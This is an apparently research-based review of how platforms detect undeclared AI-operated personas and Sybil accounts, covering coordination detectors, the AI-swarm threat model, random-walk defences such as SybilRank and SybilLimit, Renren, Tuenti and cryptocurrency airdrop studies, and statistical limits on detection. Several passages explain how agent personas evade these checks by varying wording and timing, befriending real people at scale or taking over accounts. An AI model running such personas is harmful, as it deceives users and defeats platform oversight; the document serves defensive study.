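No study from 2026 appears to have counted undeclared AI-operated accounts across a large platform. The closest studies measure AI-written text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments in 149 communities and found that AI-written comments had not increased faster in communities where people seek information than in the others. AI-written comments could still have increased at the same rate everywhere. The method would also count comments that people had polished with ChatGPT and miss agents whose writing passed as human.

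On r/RealOrAI, where Reddit users judge whether pictures and other media are AI-generated, the odds of calling a real post AI rose by about 16% a month, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). Accuracy on AI posts improved at a similar rate, so users seem to have become more suspicious of all posts rather than better at telling them apart. If people judge accounts the same way, moderators who rely on users' suspicions will receive more correct reports over time, but also more false accusations.

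### Comparing accounts with each other

Coordination detection looks for accounts that behave too similarly to be acting independently. They might post the same link within minutes of each other, or make the same unusual claim in similar words. This can expose a campaign whether people or agents run it, but it can't detect a persona that acts alone.

Independent accounts also resemble each other, especially when they react to the same news. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore divided the number of matching posts between each pair of Telegram channels by the square root of the product of the two channels' post totals. Two small channels with 200 posts each and 40 matches would score 0.2, while two large news channels with 4,000 posts each and 200 matches would score only 0.05. Without this correction, large news channels ranked above the campaign.

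Coordinated activity has exposed AI accounts on real platforms. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT. AI-text detectors couldn't distinguish these accounts from human ones, but their dense pattern of replies to and reposts of each other did. On Moltbook, Li found four accounts that produced 32% of all comments, with different accounts commenting less than a second apart. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

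Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that looking for similarities between accounts will become a less effective way to detect campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Older campaigns were repetitive because varying the content took labour. If each agent has its own slang, interests and posting hours, detectors can no longer rely on those similarities. Schroeder and colleagues present this partly as a projection, and they still recommend continuous detection because it would make campaigns more expensive to run.

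*TeleTwin* tests part of the argument. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, then added invented campaigns to their copy of the data without publishing them. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels that imitated the writing style of real ones. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional story. The researchers tried 20 kinds of campaign, each in three versions, and measured how well five detectors ranked campaign channels above real ones over two weeks.

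| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | Perfect | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Same link | Perfect | No link | Uninformative |
| Posting times | Within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague story | 0.74–0.80 |
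| Similar meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | One vague story post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Schroeder and colleagues are right that the older signals fail once a campaign varies its wording and timing, but they are only partly right about meaning, because a campaign still has to convey its message. A detector that compares meaning found every campaign with four story posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

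Quiet campaigns were much harder to detect. For one of them, the AUC was 0.87, but the ten channels ranked most suspicious usually included none from the campaign. Catching 80% of that campaign meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of real channels, compared with at most 0.3% for the louder campaigns. The wrongly flagged channels were mainly ones that relay the same sources as the campaign. They included 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels.

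Watching for longer would reduce random variation, but news channels that copy the same agencies might still score highly. If a channel keeps the same habits, doubling the period doubles both its matches and its total posts, so its score stays about the same.

The researchers also placed campaigns among the simulated channels, where every detector failed. The AUC for detection by similar meaning fell to about 0.6, mainly because the ordinary simulated channels were already about 40 times as similar to each other as real channels are. That similarity is largely a defect of the simulation, but it could become a real problem if many people write with the same few models. The detector also flagged several ordinary agents that had repeated the campaign's story after seeing it, so people persuaded by a campaign could come under suspicion.

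A simulation in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents vary less than the swarm argument assumes. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents for 50 rounds. The campaign agents knew only their goal in the first version, also knew who their teammates were in the second, and also voted on strategy in the third. The researchers ran each version three times.

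The campaign agents' posts had an average similarity of 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 in the three versions, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. Even when the campaign agents didn't know their teammates, 82% of their reposts were of each other's content. That share rose to 96% when they knew their teammates, without any planning.

Those numbers probably overstate how easy a swarm would be to detect. Half the ordinary agents supported the campaign's politics and half opposed them, so their posts would differ more than those of ten agents promoting one candidate. A fairer comparison would use independent supporters of the same candidate. The campaign's instructions also emphasised the shared goal and hashtag rather than variety in the posts.

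Neither study tested agents that had built separate personal histories over months. The added channels in *TeleTwin* had only two weeks of history, and the simulated ones had no memory beyond their example posts and the previous six hours of messages. Agents with the same operator can also post without promoting a common message. The Reddit accounts argued about the topic of each thread, so comparing their opinions might have revealed very little.

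### The accounts that studies miss

Field studies can include only AI-operated accounts that someone detected or disclosed. In a simulation, researchers know every AI account because they created it, but they also decide how it behaves.

| Evidence | Setting | How researchers knew which accounts were AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer | Real accounts on Twitter | Suspicious signs, then manual checks |
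| Jaidka and Ahmed | Real accounts on Reddit | The experimenters disclosed them |
| Li | Real accounts on Moltbook | The platform was for declared agents |
| Qiao and colleagues | Simulated bots, recorded human activity | The researchers created them |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis | Simulated campaigns, real and simulated channels | The researchers created them |
| Orlando and colleagues | Simulation only | The researchers created them |

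Qiao and colleagues note that the Twitter accounts were discovered because some of their posts accidentally revealed them as bots. The dataset is missing accounts whose operators avoided that mistake, so its results apply to fairly careless operators. TRACE-Bot's 98.5% accuracy on a dataset that includes this botnet has the same limitation. Platforms' lists of banned accounts don't solve the problem because, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out, they over-represent the kinds of accounts the platform can already detect.

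Datasets of detected AI-operated personas have survivorship bias in reverse, because they omit the personas that survive. Suppose a platform has 100 careless AI-operated personas and 900 careful ones, and investigators find 90% of the careless personas but only 1% of the careful ones. Their dataset would contain 90 careless personas and 9 careful ones. A new detector that caught 95% of careless personas and 5% of careful ones would catch about 87% of those in the dataset, but only 14% of those on the platform.

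The Reddit accounts are valuable because they became known through disclosure, so the sample isn't limited to accounts that were detected. But academics ran all 33 accounts on one forum using models from 2024, so they can't represent accounts run by fraudsters or propagandists.

A platform could get a better estimate by investigating randomly chosen accounts as thoroughly as suspicious ones. This would find some personas that had never set off an alert, and give a rough base rate. The estimate could still be too low because some personas would pass the investigation.

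## Links between accounts and Sybil detection

An account that passes a thorough investigation on its own may look suspicious once the investigator checks who its friends are or who sent it money. These links mainly help show whether one party controls many accounts. They are much weaker evidence of whether a person or an AI agent operates any one of them. The best-known defences also assume that real people seldom befriend false accounts, which was already doubtful before AI agents could keep up a friendly conversation for months.

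### Why one party can present many identities

The term "Sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about networks of computers that share work without a central authority. Such a network might store a file on five machines in case one fails or its operator cheats. The extra copies give no protection if all five are really one machine using five names. Douceur showed that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, one party can always present more than one identity, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

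A member of the network can observe only messages, so to confirm that two newcomers are different machines, the member has to set a task that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But an attacker whose computer is 500 times as fast as the weakest honest member's could solve 500 puzzles in that minute and pass as 500 newcomers. The test works only if everyone has roughly equal resources. The member also has to test all newcomers at once, because otherwise the attacker can register any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another on the same computer.

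Existing members could vouch for newcomers instead. But if admission requires three members to vouch, an attacker who already has three identities can use them to admit any number of others. An attacker can also exploit tests held at different times. If 900 honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one weak computer could satisfy three of them under one name, another three under a second name, and so on, until 300 identities had enough support to be admitted.

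Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically meet the conditions needed to prevent Sybil attacks. According to *ZAPs* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency rewards, this means that such a network can make the attacks expensive but not impossible. Researchers after Douceur therefore looked for something that an attacker couldn't easily multiply, and many settled on friendships with real people.

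### A random walk on a small network

Someone who runs Sybil accounts can link them to each other freely, but linking one to a real person's account requires that person's agreement. An attack edge is a link of trust or friendship between a real person's account and a Sybil account. If attack edges are scarce, they form a bottleneck between the real accounts and the false ones.

In an example network of seven accounts, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev are real people who are all friends with each other. X, Y and Z are Sybil accounts, also all linked to each other. Dev has accepted a friend request from X, which creates the only attack edge.

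The platform knows that Ana is real, so it starts a random walk at her account. Each step moves to a randomly chosen friend of the current account. The first step leads to Ben, Cara or Dev, each with a probability of 1/3. Only Dev has a link to X, and he has four friends, so the probability of being at X after two steps is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. After three steps, the probability of being at any of the three Sybil accounts is 11%.

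A much longer walk would be less useful, because the probability of ending at an account would eventually depend only on how many friends that account has, not on where the walk started. The Sybil accounts' share of the total probability would rise to 35%. Accounts with more friends get more visits, so the platform divides each account's probability by its number of friends. After three steps, the real people score between 0.062 and 0.074, and the Sybil accounts between 0.014 and 0.019. After a very long walk, all seven accounts would score 0.05.

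*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes SybilRank, which works in much the same way. It calculates the probabilities for a whole network at once, starting from many accounts that staff have checked. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts, so it stays small even on a large network. SybilRank then ranks the accounts by score, and moderators inspect the lowest-ranked first. Cao and colleagues chose a ranking because they thought suspending accounts automatically would wrongly remove too many real people.

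SybilRank guarantees that the number of Sybil accounts ranked above real ones is at most of order *g* log *n*, where *g* is the number of attack edges. This assumes that the attack edges lead to random real people and that the real part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that a random walk of around log *n* steps ends at a position almost independent of where it began.

### SybilGuard, SybilLimit and the cost of an attack edge

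SybilRank needs a platform with a record of every friendship. Two earlier methods, SybilGuard and SybilLimit, let each member of a network decide whether to accept another without a central record. Yu and colleagues (2008) explain in *SybilGuard* that members shouldn't base this decision on past conduct, because Sybil accounts can behave well at first and attack later, as sleeper accounts do in banking.

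Both methods use random routes, which are random walks where each account has a fixed, randomly chosen exit link for every link a route can arrive by. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. However many Sybil accounts send routes across one attack edge, the routes merge into a single path through the real network.

In SybilGuard, each account sends out a long route, and a member accepts a newcomer if their routes meet at an account where the newcomer has registered. Real people's routes are likely to meet for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. The Sybil accounts behind one attack edge have to share the places along one path, which limits the number a member can accept to order √*n* log *n* per attack edge.

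*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaces the long route with many short ones, each less likely to cross an attack edge. Accounts register only at the last link of each route. A member accepts a newcomer if they share a last link, but refuses newcomers who would overload any one link, because some of the member's own routes may have ended among Sybil accounts.

These changes reduce the limit to order log *n* Sybil accounts per attack edge. The guarantee requires a fast-mixing network and far fewer than *n* / log *n* attack edges. It covers nearly all real members, and with high probability each of them will also accept nearly all the other real members.

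The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. The table shows the formula's result without its unknown constant, alongside the averages from experiments on a simulated network of a million accounts. Those averages were about 2,000 Sybil accounts per attack edge for SybilGuard and 10 for SybilLimit.

| Attack edges | SybilGuard, from experiments | SybilLimit, from experiments | SybilLimit, from log *n* |
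|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 100,000 | 140,000 |

The limit on accepted Sybil accounts does not depend on how many the attacker creates. Someone with a billion false accounts and 100 real friends could get only about 1,400 of them accepted. But the limit grows in proportion to the number of attack edges, so the protection depends on the assumption that attack edges are hard to get.

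Yu and colleagues proved that any method relying on how fast a network mixes must let in at least a constant number of Sybil accounts per attack edge, so a better algorithm of this kind could improve on SybilLimit by at most a factor of log *n*.

### Two assumptions that pull against each other

The evidence for the other assumption, fast mixing, is conflicting. Yu and colleagues tested data from two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database that links researchers who have published together. Walks of 10 to 20 steps mixed well on all three. But a 2014 study of Sybil accounts by Yang, Wilson and colleagues cites later work by Mohaisen and others, which found that networks built on strong real-world trust, including DBLP, do not mix fast.

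A platform therefore faces a dilemma over which links to count. If it counts every accepted friend request, the network is probably well connected, but attack edges are easy to get. Counting only close relationships makes attack edges scarcer but may break the network into groups with few links between them. A walk that starts in one group might then rarely reach the others, and real people in those groups would get low scores. The engineer from Lagos could easily be one of them if her few friends on the site were other newcomers.

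SybilRank reduces this problem by starting from trusted accounts in many different communities. It also requires only that the real part of the network mix faster than the whole network, Sybil accounts included. This is more realistic than requiring fast mixing, but it still depends on attack edges being few.

### Real Sybil accounts at Renren

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) tested the assumption on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users. It studied 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as Sybils. Renren's older methods, which included tracking internet addresses, scanning for spam and acting on users' complaints, had caught about 560,000 of them. A new detector that the researchers had built with Renren caught the other 100,000 or so.

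Only 20% of the banned accounts were friends with another banned account. The rest had links only to real people, so there was no cluster of Sybil accounts that a random walk would rarely enter. (The paper's introduction gives a less extreme figure, where over 70% had no link to another banned account.)

Sybil accounts that were connected to each other were hardly easier to separate from real users. The largest connected group had 63,541 Sybil accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million attack edges (links to real users), or about 155 attack edges per account. SybilLimit's guarantee allows roughly 14 Sybil accounts per attack edge on a network of a million, so it would not limit how many accounts from this group were accepted. In every connected group, attack edges outnumbered internal links.

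Most of the links between Sybil accounts were probably accidental. Yang and colleagues examined 1,000 accounts from the largest group and found that the accounts had linked to other Sybils at random points among their links to real people. An operator who wanted the accounts to support each other would have linked them first. The software that operators used looked for popular users to befriend, and some of those users were other Sybil accounts.

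The new detector had more success because it used how often an account sent friend requests, how many people accepted them, and whether the account's friends knew each other. People accepted 26% of requests from Sybil accounts, compared with 79% from real users. In a test on 1,000 Sybil and 1,000 real accounts that volunteers had checked by hand, a simple rule based on these features caught 98.7% of the Sybil accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones.

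Renren also counted complaints from people whose accounts it had banned. Over two weeks in December 2010, complaints came to about 1.5% of bans, and roughly half the complaints were from Sybil operators trying to recover their accounts. Yang and colleagues treat the 1.5% as an upper limit on errors, but it could be too low, since some wrongly banned people may have left without complaining. The figure is also an estimate of the share of bans that were wrong, not the false positive rate.

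The study is strong evidence about spammers who act quickly. But its definition of a Sybil account excludes false accounts that behave like normal ones, and its detector doesn't try to catch them until they start to misbehave. An AI-operated persona could behave normally for years before then.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues got a much more favourable result on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. They ran SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot with about 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They first removed links from accounts with extremely large numbers of friends, some of which were well-maintained fakes, and set aside very new users, who had too few friends to judge.

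The researchers could not check every account by hand, so they inspected samples. All of the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. They then took 100 random accounts from each successive block of 50,000. Every sampled account from the lowest block was fake, as were about 90% of those from the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fake accounts that had befriended many real users.

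When Tuenti's 14 moderators inspected accounts that users had reported, only about 5% were fake. Cao and colleagues estimate that finding 180,000 fakes would take about 570 hours with SybilRank and 10,300 hours with user reports.

The 90% figure measures precision. Recall is unknown because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential. SybilRank found most of the fakes if there were 200,000, but missed most of them if there were a million. People labelled the accounts by looking at their photographs, posts and friends, so an AI-operated persona with a consistent life story might have been labelled as a real person.

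Tuenti and Renren probably gave different results because they admitted users differently. Tuenti was invitation-only, so each fake account started with a link to its inviter, which was often another fake. Of Tuenti's 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, 80% had no more than ten friends. The number of attack edges, or links between fake and real accounts, therefore depends partly on how a platform runs, and a platform that recommends strangers as friends can't be expected to have few.

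Boshmaf (2016) later tested Íntegro, a method that predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. At Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been 10% or less where the gap was tenfold. SybilRank's 90% precision from 2011 evidently doesn't apply to every part of the ranking or every period.

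### How readily people accept strangers

In 2011, researchers ran 102 fake profiles on Facebook for eight weeks, as The Register reported in *Army of 'socialbots' steal gigabytes of Facebook user data* (2011). The profiles sent friend requests to about 5,000 randomly chosen users, and about 19% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 2,079 (59%) accepted, so one mutual friend was apparently enough to reassure many of them.

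By the end, the profiles had about 30 real friends each, even though their software only posted random quotations and never held conversations. Facebook's automated defences caught about 20% of the profiles, according to Cao and colleagues, and users had reported almost all of those.

Imitating a specific person was even more effective. In a 2009 experiment, researchers copied the Facebook profiles of five people who had agreed to take part, then sent requests to their 705 friends. Each copy had an acceptance rate of at least 60%, although the friends were already connected to the real person. Invented profiles that contacted the same people usually had acceptance rates below 30%. Four friends warned the real person, but most of those who became suspicious had already accepted.

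A platform could look for pairs of accounts with the same name, the same picture and many of the same friends. This check fails when the real person has no account on the site. In a smaller test of that situation, 44 of 78 people (56%) accepted a connection request from a copied profile of someone they knew from another network.

Refused friend requests are still useful evidence. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a detector that Facebook tested on new accounts. It uses both whom an account sends requests to and how those people respond, and it reached an AUC above 0.9 after an account had sent only a few requests. This is quick enough to stop a careless fake account before it has made many friends.

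This evidence can grow stronger over time. At Renren, some people accepted a Sybil account's friend request and later removed the account, and every ban deleted the banned account's friendships. Both reduced the share of accepted requests for the Sybil accounts that lost friends, making those accounts easier to detect. This doesn't happen with an account that keeps its friends for years.

### When a persona can keep a friendship going

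Douceur's paper opens with a remark by the researcher Judith Donath that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Attack edges used to be hard to create in large numbers because they took a person's time and energy. If winning a stranger's friendship takes two hours of messages, a person working full-time would need about ten years to gain 10,000 friends, whereas an operator with enough AI agents could hold the conversations in parallel. The agents give the operator the same advantage in making friends that a much faster computer gives Douceur's attacker in solving puzzles.

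None of the friendship experiments tested agents that converse for months, so it is unclear how many people would accept them as friends or how close the friendships would become. But silent profiles averaged 30 friends in eight weeks, so capable agents seem unlikely to do worse.

More attack edges quickly make the random walk less effective. If Y befriends Ben and Z befriends Cara in the small network, each Sybil account has one real friend, and the probability of being at a Sybil account after three steps rises from 11% to 29%. The Sybil accounts then score 0.032, compared with 0.042 to 0.049 for the real people. SybilRank showed a similar decline when Cao and colleagues added 5,000 simulated Sybil accounts to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three Sybil accounts, its AUC was only about 0.70.

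A lone persona is even harder to detect. If X, Y and Z are replaced with one AI-operated persona that has befriended Ben and Cara, it scores 0.049 after three steps, almost the same as the trusted account, Ana, at 0.051. The calculation uses only the links, so a real newcomer with the same two friends would get exactly the same score, and no adjustment to the walk could tell the two apart.

A persona that imitates one journalist or one borrower needs no supporting accounts, so it may leave no cluster of linked accounts to detect. Its operator may run other personas elsewhere, but a friendship network won't show this unless the personas are linked to each other. Banks might still find that several personas share an address, and platforms might notice that their posts are similar. On the social network Renren, Sybil accounts with no friendship links to each other promoted the same blogs.

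If an agent takes over the account of a person with 200 friends, it immediately creates 200 attack edges with years of history behind them. The network looks the same as it did before the takeover, and it would also look the same if the person had asked an agent to answer her messages.

Requiring stronger links would help somewhat. A platform could count only friendships in which both people list each other as close, as Cao and colleagues suggest, or only those between people who have met in person. An agent can't easily fake a meeting. But the platform would then face the dilemma about mixing, and people whose friends are mostly online would look suspicious.

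### Graph detectors and AI-run accounts

Newer detectors use graph neural networks, which learn from an account's links together with its other features. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Individual Mimicry*, 2026) tested such detectors on a botnet run by language models. They found that ordinary AI-run accounts can interact convincingly individually but still form an unnatural network, because no agent plans the overall pattern of links. Graph detectors can identify the accounts by this pattern. When the researchers gave the botnet a more humanlike pattern, both graph-based and text-based detectors did substantially worse.

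The result is consistent with BotSim, the simulated Reddit botnet, where a graph detector did well partly because no person ever replied to a bot. Researchers built the false accounts in both studies, so neither can establish how natural the links of real AI-operated personas are. But graph detectors that score highly clearly need to be tested on false accounts with believable friends.

### Sybil wallets in cryptocurrency distributions

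Cryptocurrency projects often give free tokens to people who have used their services, in what is called an airdrop. Someone who opens 100 wallets can claim 100 shares. A public blockchain records every payment between wallets, so researchers can see links that a bank or social network would keep private.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, studied 193,701 wallet addresses from an airdrop by Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with 23,240 of them labelled "Sybil". They collected payments up to two steps away from each address in each direction, 58 million transactions in total. Their classifier used the amounts, the shape of the payment network, and the dates when a wallet first received money, made a payment and joined the airdrop.

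The classifier had a precision of 94%, a recall of 92% and an F1 of 0.93. A similar classifier that didn't use the surrounding payments reached an F1 of 0.75. Sybil wallets tended to start at around the same time, and often one central wallet had sent money to many others. *ZAPs* uses related evidence, linking wallets that received their first money from the same source and then behaved alike. A shared source can have an innocent explanation, like a shared address in a credit file, because an exchange also sends money to thousands of unrelated customers. Liu and colleagues left exchanges' own wallets out of their data because these are unlikely to be Sybil wallets.

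The accuracy figures depend heavily on how the addresses were labeled. Binance staff first found suspicious addresses through clustering and manual analysis, then took back their rewards. An address counted as Sybil if its owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal. Honest users could correct mistakes by appealing, but some may not have bothered for a small reward. Sybil wallets that the first search missed kept the label "real". The classifier may therefore have learned partly to reproduce Binance's search, including its errors.

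Other projects have relied on reports. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) uses 150 groups of wallets (3,551 wallets in total) that passed a check after users reported them to Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. It also uses a list of reported attackers from LayerZero, a similar project. Reports add the judgment of independent observers, but people can report only the groups they notice, which are probably the larger and less careful ones.

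Here too, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. Sybil wallets made up 12% of Liu and colleagues' data. If the test data had the same proportion, the false positive rate was about 0.8%. On a service where 1% of wallets were Sybil, only about 55% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

None of these datasets records whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person operated the wallets. They are also poor evidence about operators who maintain wallets for a long time. Liu and colleagues excluded addresses active for more than a year, about 2.6% of the data, because Sybil operators usually abandon wallets quickly. That was reasonable for catching people who want a quick reward, but it removed the wallets that would most resemble a long-lived persona.

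## How much evidence a long observation can give

A wallet, loan or social media account that stays active for years leaves a long record, but this helps a detector only if personas and people behave differently within it. Statisticians treat the problem as a choice between two probability distributions: P, which describes how people behave in a session, and Q, which describes how an AI-operated persona behaves. If P and Q differ even slightly, a detector can in theory make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it, though real accounts only partly meet the conditions for this.

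### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose people scroll to the bottom of a page in 50% of their sessions and personas do so in 60% (invented figures). A session with a full scroll is then 1.2 times as probable for a persona as for a person. A session without one is 0.8 times as probable, which slightly favours a person. If the sessions are independent, the detector can multiply these likelihood ratios. For a persona that scrolls fully in six of ten sessions, the product is 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22.

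Adding the logarithms of the ratios gives the same answer and is easier to work with. The average amount that a persona's session adds to the total is the relative entropy, written D(Q||P):

D(Q||P) = 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02

A real person's session subtracts about the same amount on average, so the totals for people and personas drift apart.

| Sessions | Typical likelihood ratio for a persona | AUC |
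|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 7.5 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 690 | About 1 million to 1 | Over 0.999 |

A likelihood ratio of 7.5 to 1 is far too weak to justify closing someone's account, even though an AUC of 0.92 would look good in a research paper.

Suppose the detector flags an account only when the ratio reaches a million to one. For every record above that threshold, the probability under P is at most a millionth of the probability under Q. The probabilities under Q can't add up to more than 1, so those under P can't add up to more than one in a million, and that is the highest possible false positive rate. The limit holds even if the detector checks the total after every session. Since each session adds D on average, the number of sessions needed is roughly

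n = ln(1 / false positive rate) / D(Q||P)

For a false positive rate of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8. With D = 0.02, the detector needs about 690 sessions, or nearly a year at two sessions a day. With D = 0.002, it needs about 6,900, or more than nine years. The smaller D corresponds to personas that scroll fully in about 53% of sessions instead of 60%. A difference about a third as large therefore takes ten times as long to detect.

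A better detection method wouldn't shorten the wait much. The formula comes from the Chernoff–Stein lemma, a classical result that Lami (2025) sets out in *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications*. When a detector may miss only a small, fixed share of personas, D(Q||P) is the fastest rate at which its false positive rate can shrink as observations accumulate. But the formula gives only the average wait. In the scrolling example, a little over half of personas would reach the threshold within 690 sessions, and catching 95% of them would take about 1,200.

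The undisguised browser agents in the website studies differed so much from people that a single visit was often enough to detect them. The formula matters for personas that don't leave such obvious traces.

### Two theorems about AI-written text

In 2023, two groups of researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether detectors could keep working as language models improved. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, 2023) proved a limit on detection based on total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. In the scrolling example, the TV for a single session is 0.1.

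At any cut-off, a detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector therefore catches no more than 21% of AI texts. Applying this limit at every cut-off gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

which for a TV of 0.2 is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, including one person's writing and the output of a model trained to imitate that person. Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that TV will fall as models improve, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced text closer to ordinary web text. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups, which discards most of what makes a style recognisable.

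Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to examine. Their main example is a Twitter account with many posts. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, and so does the limit on AUC. The number of posts needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single posts, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

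Under Pinsker's inequality, D is at least 2 × TV². If TV is 0.1 per session, D is at least 0.02, so the average wait is at most about 690 independent sessions. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses the same inequality to argue that detection will eventually fail.

Both theorems are correct, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains why they don't conflict. Sadasivan and colleagues calculated what a detector can learn from one observation when the distributions are close, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculated what it can learn from many observations if the distributions differ at all. If P and Q were identical, D would be zero and no amount of observation would help. Chakraborty and colleagues' result is more relevant to an account with thousands of posts, but it also requires that the detector know both distributions and that neither distribution change.

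### Why a real account gives less

Sessions on a real account are not independent. Someone on holiday may behave unusually for a week, and the 14 sessions from that week then provide little more evidence than one. If every week's sessions were this dependent, the detector would need 690 weeks instead of 690 sessions, which is about 13 years. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers dependent samples and also requires more of them.

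Lasting differences between people cause a more serious problem. Suppose one real person in 1,000 habitually scrolls fully in 60% of sessions, as the personas do. A long record would establish an account's habit precisely, but the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1,000 to 1, because one person in 1,000 would produce the same kind of record. Lami describes the general rule for cases where each side is a family of distributions instead of a single one. If the detector has to work for every member, the closest pair determines how quickly errors shrink. If some people behave exactly as some personas do, errors for that pair don't shrink at all.

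Schnell gives an example from a 2023 study by Liang and others, who ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. The 18 essays used especially predictable wording, so the seven matching results were much weaker evidence than seven independent ones. A second essay by one of these students would probably have been just as predictable and set off the same detectors.

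This problem is smaller when a detector's makers know whom they are testing. Schnell also cites work by Jiang and others, who built detectors for one graduate admissions exam. The detectors separated human and ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and the researchers found no disadvantage for non-native speakers. A bank or dating site could train a detector on its own customers' writing, though that writing varies more than essays for a single exam.

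The detector also relies on an estimate of Q, which may be wrong. Suppose the estimate is that personas scroll fully in 70% of sessions, when the true figure is 60%. An average persona session would then change the total by 0.6 × ln 1.4 + 0.4 × ln 0.6, or about −0.002. The total would slowly fall, so a longer observation would make the persona look more like a person. A detector can guard against this by testing many versions of Q at once. If one of the versions is close to the truth, testing 1,000 of them without increasing false positives would raise the average wait only from 690 sessions to about 1,040.

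Even a correct description of Q goes out of date when the operator updates the agent. If an update removed the scrolling habit after six months, the next six months of ordinary sessions would roughly cancel the evidence already collected. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends training detectors on older data and testing them on newer data, which would at least show how quickly the detectors become outdated.

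A false positive rate of one in a million is very hard to verify. A detector would have to test about 3 million confirmed real people without flagging any as AI before its operator could be 95% confident that the rate is that low. Until then, the claimed rate depends on the model of human behaviour being right about extremely unusual people.

### Pooling evidence from several accounts

An operator who runs many personas may give them all the same small defect. If 100 accounts share a defect with D = 0.002, the detector can add up their evidence and reach the million-to-one threshold after about 69 sessions each. At two sessions a day, that takes five weeks, compared with nine years for a single account.

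For this to work, the detector needs a separate reason to group the accounts, such as a shared payment card. Without one, it has to search for the group, and a platform with a million accounts contains about 10⁴⁴² possible groups of 100, so some innocent groups would look suspicious by chance. With the simplest correction for so many comparisons, the detector would need roughly 5,000 sessions per account, not much better than the 6,900 it needs for one account alone. The address checks that lenders use and the payment links between cryptocurrency wallets are therefore valuable even when they prove little themselves, because the detector can use them to choose which records to combine.

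A single event can give strong evidence that accounts share an operator. Suppose 20 accounts that share a payment card all go silent during the same hour, perhaps because their operator's server failed. If a real account has a one-half probability of being silent at that time of day, each silence favours a shared operator by only 2 to 1, but together they favour it by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The calculation fails if real owners had a common reason to be offline, such as a public holiday or a platform fault.

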